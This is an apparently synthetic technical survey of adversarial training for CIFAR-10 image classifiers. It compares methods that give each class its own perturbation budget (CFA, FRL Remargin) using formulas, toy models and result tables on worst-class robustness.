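# Class-dependent perturbation budgets in adversarial training

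## Adversarial training, perturbation budgets and the gap between classes

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer the same when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to an input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that score an image for each class on a fixed list. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten equally large classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network trained on it in the ordinary way does well on new photographs but fails completely when an attacker with access to the network adjusts the pixels. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that such a network had errors of around 7% per class on unmodified images and 100% under attack.

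Adversarial training partly repairs this damage. The standard form sets the same limit on the size of changes to every image, regardless of class, and the resulting networks are far more robust on some classes than others. Several groups have therefore tried setting a separate limit for each class, but they disagree about which classes should get the larger one.

### How an attack works

Take an image $x$ that a network $f$ correctly assigns to class $y$. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, a second image $z$ is an adversarial example if it is a valid image, if it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, and if the network assigns it to some class other than $y$. The distance is usually the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value:

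$$\|z - x\|_\infty = \max_j |z_j - x_j| \le \epsilon$$

The images that satisfy this inequality form the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$, which is geometrically a cube. The radius $\epsilon$ is also called the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 it is normally 8/255, which means the attacker can raise or lower each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. A change this small is hard to see, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values of the image by the full 8 at once.

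Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one objective. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Training then looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

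In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ inside the ball that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

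1. Start from a random point inside the ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Project back: wherever the total change exceeds $\epsilon$, cut it to $\epsilon$.
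5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. A pixel value that moved in the same direction at every step would change by 14, but the projection limits the change to 8. The trainer then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

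In early work on adversarial training, a wide network's accuracy on unmodified test images fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8%.

### Two training losses

Most of the class-dependent methods build on one of two losses. PGD training is the objective above, with the average over $n$ training images in place of the expectation and cross-entropy (CE, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class) as the loss:

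$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

TRADES comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. In the notation that later papers use, its loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_i+\delta_i)\big) \Big]$$

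KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. TRADES has a separate loss term for classifying clean images correctly, whereas PGD training uses the unmodified image $x_i$ only as the centre of the ball. The second part of the TRADES loss penalizes any change in the output under attack, even a change away from a wrong answer, because it does not use the label.

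At $\epsilon = 0$ the TRADES penalty vanishes and both losses reduce to ordinary training. The difference between them grows with the budget. With a very large budget, PGD training gives the network only heavily distorted images to learn from, while TRADES keeps its loss term on clean images. So when someone reports that a larger or smaller budget helped a class, it matters which loss they used.

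The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, controls the trade-off between accuracy on unmodified images and resistance to attack. When they raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and accuracy on unmodified images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### Measuring protection

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker can make any change within the test radius. Both can be computed for one class at a time, and worst-class robust accuracy is the lowest robust accuracy of any class.

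An image can count against robust accuracy in two ways. The network may get it wrong before anyone touches it, or get it right and lose it under attack. Zhang and colleagues call the share of images lost under attack the boundary error, since these images lie within $\epsilon$ of the network's decision boundary, and the errors add up exactly:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

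Xu and colleagues apply the same identity within each class. Two classes with equal robust accuracy can then need different remedies, because the network may misclassify images in one class even without perturbation, while in the other it may classify them correctly until they are perturbed.

In practice, researchers estimate robust accuracy by running a particular attack and counting the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so this estimate is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a network look safer than it is. Croce and Hein traced failures of the ordinary PGD attack to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives its predicted class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction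 to follow. For one published defence, dividing all the network's output scores by a constant made PGD effective again without changing any of the network's decisions.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third searches for the smallest input change that alters the network's prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. Across more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack nearly always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

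*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced adaptive auto attack (A3), a test of similar strength that needs less computation. A3 uses its first successful attacks to choose starting points that work against a given network, and it stops attacking images on which it seems unlikely to succeed. On nearly 50 defended networks, it reduced robust accuracy further than earlier tests did, with about a tenth of the iterations. Figures from plain PGD, AutoAttack and A3 are not interchangeable, so comparisons between papers that used different tests need care.

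### The gap on CIFAR-10

Later work often cites an example from Xu and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and tested it with a PGD attack of radius 8/255. Boundary error here is the model's accuracy on clean inputs minus its accuracy under attack.

| Class | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automobile | 93% | 67% | 26% |
| Cat | 65% | 17% | 48% |

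Robust accuracy is 50 points lower for cats than for automobiles. Of that gap, 28 points come from clean accuracy and 22 from boundary error. The attack made the network misclassify about 28% of the automobiles it had recognized and about 74% of the cats. The classes are equally large, so a shortage of cat pictures cannot explain the gap.

Only a little of the difference existed before adversarial training. In the same study's class-by-class table (which differs from the headline figures by a point or so), the ordinarily trained network misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of automobiles. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on cats by 23.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 17.3. For automobiles, clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points and robust accuracy rose by 65.7. Xu and colleagues saw similar disparities with a larger network, a dataset of house numbers, and other kinds of attack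 and defence.

These figures come from 2021 and a small network. Overall robust accuracy has since improved, but the standard methods still leave it uneven across classes. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of the two losses. Under AutoAttack, PGD training gave 46.4% average and 16.8% worst-class robust accuracy, and TRADES gave 48.2% and 25.9%. Under plain PGD, a weaker attack, the PGD-trained network reached 49.3% and 21.0%. AutoAttack thus lowered the average by about three points and the worst class by more than four, and the TRADES network showed the same pattern. A paper that tests only with plain PGD therefore probably overstates robust accuracy most for the hardest class.

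In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) computed class-by-class robustness scores for a larger set of networks, 17 CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and dog in the other four; automobile was the strongest in ten. The scores are certified lower bounds for changes measured by Euclidean length, not accuracies under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and several of the models date from 2019 and 2020. The scores therefore support the ranking of the classes but can't be used to update the percentages above.

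Researchers call classes like cat "hard" and classes like automobile "easy". *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) splits the CIFAR-10 classes in half, with bird, cat, deer, dog and frog as the hard ones. But these terms are relative. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) treat deer as easy when they compare it with bird.

### What can differ by class

Three settings in the training loss can take a separate value for each class $y$: the radius $\epsilon_y$, the regularization weight $\beta_y$ and the loss weight $w_y$. Put into TRADES all together, they give

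$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{y_i}\Big[ \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \beta_{y_i} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{y_i}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_i+\delta_i)\big) \Big]$$

Raising $w_y$ increases the loss from every mistake on class $y$, whether the image is clean or attacked. Raising $\beta_y$ shifts the balance within the class from clean accuracy towards stability under attack. Raising $\epsilon_y$ changes the attack itself, so the network trains on more distorted images of that class. PGD training has no $\beta$, so only the radius and the loss weight can vary by class.

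Class-dependent radii are used only during training, when the program knows each image's label and can look up the matching budget. An attacker doesn't have to make smaller changes to images of cats than to images of trucks, so the standard evaluation applies one test radius, normally 8/255, to every class. Researchers therefore still use attacks of 8/255 to measure the robust accuracy of a class trained with a budget of 6/255.

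The training budget also doesn't mark the exact point where protection ends. Mądry and colleagues trained networks at one radius and attacked them at several. Accuracy below the training radius was as good as at that radius or better. Above it, accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply after a short distance, but they report no such drop for CIFAR-10. All classes had the same budget in that experiment. Different budgets add a complication, because cat and dog share one boundary and the budget of either class can move it.

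Proposals for setting $\epsilon_y$ conflict on whether hard classes should get smaller or larger budgets. *CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives hard classes smaller budgets than easy ones. The Remargin variant of Fair Robust Learning, by Xu and colleagues, enlarges the budget of any class whose boundary error is too high, up to a cap of 16/255. Lee and colleagues move budget to hard classes from the easier classes that resemble them. All three groups report better worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same test radius of 8/255, though their full methods change other settings along with the budget. The cat class has both low clean accuracy and high boundary error, so CFA shrinks its budget and the other two methods enlarge it.

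## The case for smaller budgets on hard classes

CFA rests on the idea that strong attacks during training harm hard classes more than easy ones and help them less. Training against larger perturbations pushes a network towards features that small pixel changes cannot destroy. If those features carry little information about cats, the network gets worse at recognizing cats in unperturbed images and gains little robustness. Wei and colleagues conclude that hard classes should face weaker attacks during training than easy ones. They support this with a mathematical model, experiments that vary attack strength, and a training method that sets each class's budget automatically.

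### A model with one reliable feature

The model has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ (easy) and $y=-1$ (hard). Each input consists of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_y \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_y \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The first feature is always 1 or −1, so an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot flip its sign. But the feature is sometimes wrong, more often for the hard class ($p_{+1} > p_{-1}$). Each of the other features leans towards the correct side by a small amount $\eta$, with much larger random noise. A classifier that adds up enough of them is very accurate on clean inputs, but an attacker can make them all lean the wrong way by shifting each by more than $\eta$.

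The classifier combines the two kinds of feature:

$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(x_1 + \frac{x_2+\dots+x_{d+1}}{w}\Big)$$

Both classes share the number $w$ (unrelated to the loss weights $w_y$ above), which sets how heavily the classifier relies on the reliable feature compared with the fragile ones.

The effect of an attack is easy to work out under the simplifying assumption that the attacker changes only the fragile features. An attack of radius $\epsilon$ then reduces their lean from $\eta$ to $\eta-\epsilon$, and the accuracy on class $y$ is

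$$p_y\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\eta-\epsilon)+w}{\sqrt d}\right) + (1-p_y)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\eta-\epsilon)-w}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first term covers inputs whose reliable feature is right, and the second covers inputs whose reliable feature is wrong, so that the fragile features have to outvote it. For a training radius below $\eta$, the value of $w$ that gives the highest accuracy over both classes together is

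$$w^*(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{2(\eta-\epsilon)}\,\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{p_{+1}+p_{-1}}{2}$$

This grows with $\epsilon$ and goes to infinity as $\epsilon$ approaches $\eta$. A stronger training attack makes the classifier rely more on $x_1$, the less reliable feature for the hard class.

Wei and colleagues prove that, in this model, the hard class has lower accuracy than the easy class at any given $w$, and that the best $w$ grows with the training radius, for radii up to $\eta$. In their Theorem 4, the test attack has radius $2\eta$, twice the largest training radius, and a stronger training attack raises robust accuracy less for the hard class than for the easy one. This is because, by the formula above, a small increase in $w$ always changes the easy class's accuracy more favourably than the hard class's, on clean and attacked inputs alike, and the difference is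 proportional to $p_{+1}-p_{-1}$.

As an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose there are 100 fragile features with $\eta = 0.2$ and a reliable feature that is right 90% of the time for the easy class and 70% for the hard class. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under an attack of radius $2\eta = 0.4$.

| Training radius | $w$ | Easy class, clean / robust | Hard class, clean / robust |
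| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.5 | 98.7% / 4.5% | 97.9% / 3.7% |
| 0.15 | 13.9 | 97.3% / 24.3% | 91.9% / 18.9% |
| 0.18 | 34.7 | 90.7% / 83.6% | 72.1% / 65.0% |

Between the first row and the last, the easy class loses 8 points of clean accuracy and gains 79 points of robust accuracy, while the hard class loses 26 and gains 61. The trade-off is therefore worse for the hard class, as Wei and colleagues argue.

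But the hard class still gains 61 points. Its robust accuracy rises with every increase in the training radius, so someone who cared only about the worst class under attack would choose the strongest training attack in the table. The model supports using smaller budgets on hard classes to preserve their clean accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect that a weaker attack would make them more robust.

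The model is also poorly suited to studying trade-offs between classes. It has one adjustable parameter, and robust accuracy at $2\eta$ rises with that parameter for both classes. Any change to training that improves one class's robust accuracy therefore improves the other's too, whereas in a real network, classifying more of the input space as cat can leave less of it for dog.

### Sweeps of a shared radius

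The effect is stronger in real networks than in the theorem. Wei and colleagues trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD training, at radii from 2/255 to 16/255, and attacked all of them at 8/255. Each network used the same radius for every class. They then compared each class's robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, saved when robustness was highest, and the last checkpoint, saved at the end of training.

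At the best checkpoints, the easy classes kept gaining robustness as the training radius grew past 8/255, while the hard classes lost some. This goes beyond Theorem 4, where the hard class still gains robustness, but less than the easy class. It is the paper's most direct support for the claim that different attack strengths work best for different classes.

At the last checkpoints the pattern disappears, and all classes, including the hard ones, gain from a larger radius. Whether hard classes do better with a smaller radius therefore depends on when training stops, which suggests that overfitting is involved.

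Hard classes begin to lose robustness only when the budget exceeds the usual 8/255. This is a good reason not to raise a hard class's budget above that value, but a weaker reason to cut it below, as CFA does.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar sweep of $\beta$, the weight of the TRADES penalty, and concluded that hard classes do better with weaker regularization than easy ones. As with a larger radius, the added stability from a larger $\beta$ is of little use on an image that the network misclassifies anyway. After adversarial training, the network already misclassifies a third or more of the clean cat images, which leaves fewer correct predictions for the penalty to stabilize.

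In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) trained networks of three sizes, using the same radius for every class, at 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Average robust accuracy and its variance across classes both rose as the training radius grew. They found the same trend with PGD training and TRADES, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

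Their figures for four classes, from a ResNet-50 trained with PGD, show hard classes losing robustness outright. The test attack has radius 16/255 and uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step instead of the many that PGD takes.

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
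| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Ships gained 28 points over this range and cats lost about 4. Ma and colleagues interpret this as adversarial training improving its average at the expense of the vulnerable classes.

The decline for cats may be partly an effect of using FGSM, a weak attack, however. Under a 20-step PGD attack of the same radius, the 4/255 network's average robust accuracy fell from 28.9% to 3.3%, while the 16/255 network's fell from 41.3% to 23.9%. If cats followed the average, PGD would eliminate most of the 12.0% in the table's first row and a smaller share of the 7.8% in the last, and the decline could shrink or become a gain. Ma and colleagues give no class-by-class figures under PGD that would settle this.

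The variance across classes also needs to be read alongside the average, because when average robust accuracy is 3%, every class is close to zero and the classes can't differ much. For the ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD at 16/255, raising the training radius from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the standard deviation across classes from about 3 points to about 11, but the average rose from 3.5% to 22.5%, so the spread shrank relative to the average. Under FGSM, the ResNet-50 became more uneven across classes both in absolute terms and relative to the average.

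Ma and colleagues ran all their tests at a radius of 16/255 or 20/255, so no training radius exceeded the test radius. Wei and colleagues tested at 8/255 and found losses for hard classes at training radii above that. Both sets of results support smaller budgets for hard classes, but they cover different training radii relative to the test radius, so neither can substitute for the other.

### Shared radii and separate radii

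All the evidence so far comes from sweeps that change the radius for every class at once, whereas CFA lowers it for hard classes and raises it for easy ones within the same training run. The sweeps may not predict CFA's effect, because classes share boundaries and a class's accuracy can depend on its neighbours' radii as well as its own. A hard class may lose accuracy in a sweep because its neighbours are also trained with a larger radius.

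Ma and colleagues also provide a theory of the shared case. Their two classes are normally distributed clouds of points, and a linear classifier separates them. They prove that when the harder class is at least as widely spread as the easier one, the variance of robust accuracy grows with the shared training radius. Here the hard class's error actually rises, unlike in CFA's model. (If the two spreads are equal, the disparity comes from one class being more common than the other, so that case does not describe CIFAR-10. Unequal spreads produce it without any imbalance.)

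Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, take a similar model and let the radii differ. The centres of the two classes lie at $\eta$ and $-\eta$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The easy class has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the hard class $K\sigma$, with $K>1$. The easy class trains with radius $\epsilon$ and the hard class with radius $\rho\epsilon$. They show that if

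$$K < \exp\!\left(\frac{d(\eta-\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

so that the spreads are not too unequal, then increasing $\rho$ lowers both the clean error and the robust error of the hard class and raises both errors of the easy class. This is the opposite of CFA's direction.

A one-dimensional example makes the difference between shared and separate radii concrete. Take $\eta=2$, $\sigma=1$ and $K=2$, and test robustness at radius 0.2. The optimal boundary then gives the hard class these errors:

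| Radius for easy class | Radius for hard class | Hard class, clean error | Hard class, robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.1% | 15.4% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 13.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 12.6% | 14.8% |

The hard class does worse when the shared radius rises from zero in the first row to 0.2 in the second, but this doesn't mean that it needs a smaller radius. In the third row, its radius returns to zero while the easy class's stays at 0.2, and the hard class does even worse. Doubling the hard class's radius from 0.2 instead, in the fourth row, helps it.

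An attack moves the training points of a class towards the boundary, and the classifier responds by moving the boundary away from them. A larger budget for one class therefore pushes the boundary further into the other class's region. When both budgets grow equally, the two clouds of points come closer together, and the classifier makes the fewest mistakes overall by misclassifying more of the wide, sparse cloud to avoid errors on the dense one. In the sweep, the easy class's larger budget hurts the hard class, and the hard class's own larger budget offsets part of the damage.

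This doesn't refute CFA. In the model of Zhou and colleagues, all the features are equally reliable, so the attack can only shift a boundary, whereas in CFA's model it can only change which features the classifier relies on. Training a deep network presumably involves both effects, and we can't tell from either model which is larger. The example does show that sweeps of a shared radius, however carefully done, cannot establish what separate radii will do. That requires an experiment in which the classes have different budgets. Wei and colleagues ran one, which is their best answer to the objection.

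### How CFA sets the budgets

CFA has no fixed list of hard and easy classes. It tracks $t_k$, the share of class $k$'s training images that the network classifies correctly under the training attack, and adjusts the settings of each class as training goes on:

$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda_1 + t_k)\,\epsilon, \qquad \beta_k = (\lambda_2 + t_k)\,\beta$$

Here $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ are the values that a standard run would use for every class, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are constants that the trainer chooses. The training loop already computes the network's output on every adversarial example, so tracking $t_k$ adds almost no overhead.

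The example command in Wei and colleagues' released code sets $\lambda_1 = 0.5$. With the usual $\epsilon = 8/255$, a hard class with $t_k = 0.3$ gets a budget of $(0.5+0.3)\times 8/255 = 6.4/255$, and an easy class with $t_k = 0.8$ gets $(0.5+0.8)\times 8/255 = 10.4/255$. A class keeps the usual 8/255 if the network withstands the attack on half of that class's training images. Budgets can range from 4/255 to 12/255.

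A feedback loop in the rule keeps the budgets from growing or shrinking indefinitely. A smaller budget for a hard class weakens the attack on it, so the model classifies more of its attacked training images correctly, $t_k$ rises, and the budget goes partway back up. The reverse happens for an easy class. Each budget settles at the value where the resulting accuracy makes the rule give the same budget again.

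Suppose a hard class has $t_k = 0.30$ at a budget of 8/255, and each reduction of 1/255 raises $t_k$ by 0.04. The rule first cuts the budget to 6.4/255, where $t_k$ is 0.364. The next update raises the budget to about 6.9/255, the one after that lowers it to about 6.7/255, and it converges to 6.8/255. An easy class with the same sensitivity that starts at $t_k = 0.80$ gets a budget of 10.4/255 from the first update and ends up near 9.8/255. The gap between the two budgets therefore shrinks from 4/255 after the first update to 3/255. In a real run, the network keeps changing and each class's accuracy also depends on the other classes' budgets, so the values that the budgets converge toward change during training.

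The rule doesn't keep the average budget at 8/255. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, the average is above 8/255 whenever average robust accuracy on the training images is above 50%. Late in training, as the network fits its training images more closely, $t_k$ can rise for every class, which raises every budget. When CFA is compared with standard training at 8/255, the two may therefore differ in the overall strength of the attack as well as in how that strength is divided among the classes.

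For TRADES there is a further complication. The loss on one image is a clean term plus $\beta_k$ times a penalty, so a class with a large $\beta_k$ would have a larger total weight in training. The easy classes have the largest $\beta_k$, and they would pull the network further in their favour. Wei and colleagues therefore divide by $1+\beta_k$. For an image $x$ of class $k$ the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta_k}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,k\big) + \frac{\beta_k}{1+\beta_k}\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_k} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

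and the two coefficients add up to 1 for every class.

This normalization also changes the weight of each class's clean term. With $\beta = 6$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.4$, a hard class with $t_k = 0.3$ gets $\beta_k = 4.2$ and a clean-term coefficient of about 0.19, while an easy class with $t_k = 0.8$ gets $\beta_k = 7.2$ and a coefficient of about 0.12. Mistakes on clean images therefore count nearly 60% more for the hard class than for the easy one, whereas in ordinary TRADES they count the same. Part of CFA's effect on hard classes under TRADES is thus to put more weight on classifying their clean images correctly.

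Regularization for hard classes is also weaker only relative to that for easy classes. When Wei and colleagues used $\lambda_2 = 0.4$, CFA mostly strengthened the regularization of easy classes by raising their $\beta_k$, and left hard classes near $\beta_k = 6$, about where TRADES would have put them.

The last component of CFA is what Wei and colleagues call fairness-aware weight averaging. Many training methods keep a running average of the network's weights, since the averaged network is usually more robust than the network at any one moment. But the accuracy of the hardest class varies a lot during adversarial training, and including weights from moments when it is low somewhat reduces the averaged network's accuracy on that class. CFA sets aside part of the training data for validation, measures the robust accuracy of the worst class on it, and adds the current weights to the average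 only if that accuracy is above a threshold. The example command uses a threshold of 0.2, or 20%.

### Results of the full method

Wei and colleagues tested CFA on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, at a radius of 8/255 for every class:

| Training method | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 46.7% | 20.1% |
| PGD training with CFA | 50.1% | 24.4% |
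| TRADES | 48.3% | 21.7% |
| TRADES with CFA | 50.1% | 26.5% |

The worst class gained 4.3 points with PGD training and 4.8 with TRADES, and the average also rose. This is surprising if the boundary-shifting model is taken as a full account of what happens in a network. Under that model, a smaller budget for the hard class and a larger one for the easy class should each make the hard class less robust.

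CFA changes the weight averaging as well as the budgets, and with TRADES it also changes the regularization, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the budgets.

CFA has a smaller lead in another group's comparison. Zhao and colleagues report 50.4% average and 26.7% worst-class robust accuracy for CFA on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, almost the same as Wei and colleagues report for TRADES with CFA. The two groups differ on the baseline, since ordinary TRADES reached 25.9% on the worst class for Zhao and colleagues but 21.7% for Wei and colleagues. If the CFA network tested by Zhao and colleagues also used TRADES, its advantage on the worst class was 0.8 points, or 8 of the 1,000 test images in that class. Its advantage over their PGD-trained network was almost 10 points. Worst-class accuracy depends on a single class and varies much more between runs and checkpoints than the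 average does, so a gain of four or five points over one baseline is weaker evidence than it looks.

On CIFAR-100, the hardest class remains almost unprotected. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports that TRADES with CFA has an average robust accuracy of 24.6%, but 2% on the worst class. Each class has 100 test images, so the network classified two of that class's images correctly under attack. Its worst-class accuracy on clean images was 23%.

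## The case for larger budgets on hard classes

If a class has high boundary error, training needs to move the decision boundary away from its images, and using larger perturbations for that class is a direct way to do that. Xu and colleagues justify the Remargin variant of Fair Robust Learning (FRL) this way, citing earlier findings that training at a larger radius makes a network more robust to attacks of the usual size.

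### Why FRL splits robust error

FRL aims to keep the error of every class close to the average. Robust error alone is an awkward target because it includes clean error. A trainer who puts more weight on the robust error of cats also puts more weight on misclassified clean cats, and can't control which of the two improves. Xu and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each part. With $R_{\text{nat},i}$ and $R_{\text{bndy},i}$ for the clean and boundary error of class $i$, and the same symbols without $i$ for the averages, they minimize total error subject to

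$$R_{\text{nat},i} - R_{\text{nat}} \le \tau_1, \qquad R_{\text{bndy},i} - R_{\text{bndy}} \le \tau_2$$

The tolerances $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are 5% or 7% in their experiments.

The two parts rank the classes differently. These figures are for a ResNet-18 after ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10:

| Class | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 34.8% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
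| Deer | 20.8% | 53.9% | 74.7% |
| Dog | 26.9% | 39.5% | 66.4% |
| Frog | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |
| Automobile | 6.1% | 28.2% | 34.3% |

Cat has the highest clean error, but deer has the highest boundary error. Dog and frog have nearly the same boundary error, although the network misclassifies more than twice as many clean dog images as clean frog images. CFA sets budgets by robust accuracy on the training images, so it would probably rank dog as much harder than frog, while a rule based on boundary error would rank them almost equally. Part of the disagreement over hard classes is therefore about which classes count as hard. That doesn't explain the disagreement over cat, whose clean and boundary errors are both well above average.

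FRL starts from an adversarially trained network. It measures both errors on 300 images per class held out from the training set, adjusts each class's settings, trains further and repeats. In the Reweight variant, the settings are loss weights, and a class that exceeds the limit on either error gets more weight on that error. Gradient descent can't minimize boundary error directly because it is a count of images, so FRL substitutes the KL penalty from TRADES. Raising a class's boundary weight therefore works much like raising its $\beta_y$.

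### The deer experiment

Xu and colleagues found that reweighting did little to reduce the worst boundary error, and they tested why on a single CIFAR-10 class, deer. In one group of runs, they multiplied the weight on the boundary error of deer by factors from 1 to 4.5 and left the other classes alone. In another, they multiplied the perturbation radius for deer by factors from 1 to 2.5, giving radii from 8/255 to 20/255.

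Giving deer more weight lowered their boundary error but raised their clean error. The network misclassified more clean deer images, though its predictions on the rest were more stable. A larger perturbation radius lowered both the boundary error and the robust error of deer without raising their clean error.

The result for weights agrees with CFA, which also treats strong regularization as harmful to hard classes, but the result for radii does not. When Wei and colleagues raised the radius for all classes together, deer was among the classes whose robustness at the best checkpoints fell once the radius exceeded 8/255. Here, deer gained robustness when only its own radius grew. The two findings are compatible if much of the harm in Wei and colleagues' experiment came from the larger radii of other classes, as in the boundary-shifting model of Zhou and colleagues.

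In this experiment, Xu and colleagues plot errors only for deer, so we can't see how the larger radius affected horses or other classes that the network might confuse with deer. Lee and colleagues' method explicitly disadvantages such classes. Deer is also a favourable choice because it has the highest boundary error of any class but only a moderately high clean error. The network makes far more clean errors on cats, and a larger radius may harm accuracy more on that class.

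### The Remargin rule

After each evaluation, Remargin multiplies the radius of class $i$ by a factor that depends on its boundary error:

$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \epsilon_i \cdot \exp\big(\alpha\,(R_{\text{bndy},i} - \tau)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is an update rate, which starts at 0.05 and falls every 40 epochs (passes through the training images). The cap of 16/255 prevents very large perturbations, which would reduce clean accuracy too much.

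Their PGD-trained network had a boundary error of 55.9% on its worst class. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.05$, one update multiplies the radius of that class by

$$\exp\big(0.05 \times (0.559 - 0.05)\big) = \exp(0.02545) \approx 1.026$$

so a radius of 8/255 becomes about 8.2/255. At that rate the class would reach the cap after 28 updates.

As printed, the formula subtracts only the tolerance $\tau$ from a class's boundary error, whereas the limits above also subtract the average boundary error. Every class in the table has a boundary error far above 5%, so the printed formula enlarges every radius, including automobile's. If the formula also subtracted the average, it would enlarge the radius only for classes with boundary errors well above average and shrink it for the others. The table below compares both versions from a starting radius of 8/255, with boundary errors held fixed at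 55.9% for the worst class, 28.2% for automobile and 40.9% on average.

| Version of the rule | Worst class after 1 update | Worst class after 40 | Automobile after 1 update | Automobile after 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As printed | 8.2/255 | 16/255 (cap) | 8.1/255 | 12.7/255 |
| Relative to the average | 8.0/255 | 9.8/255 | 7.9/255 | 5.6/255 |

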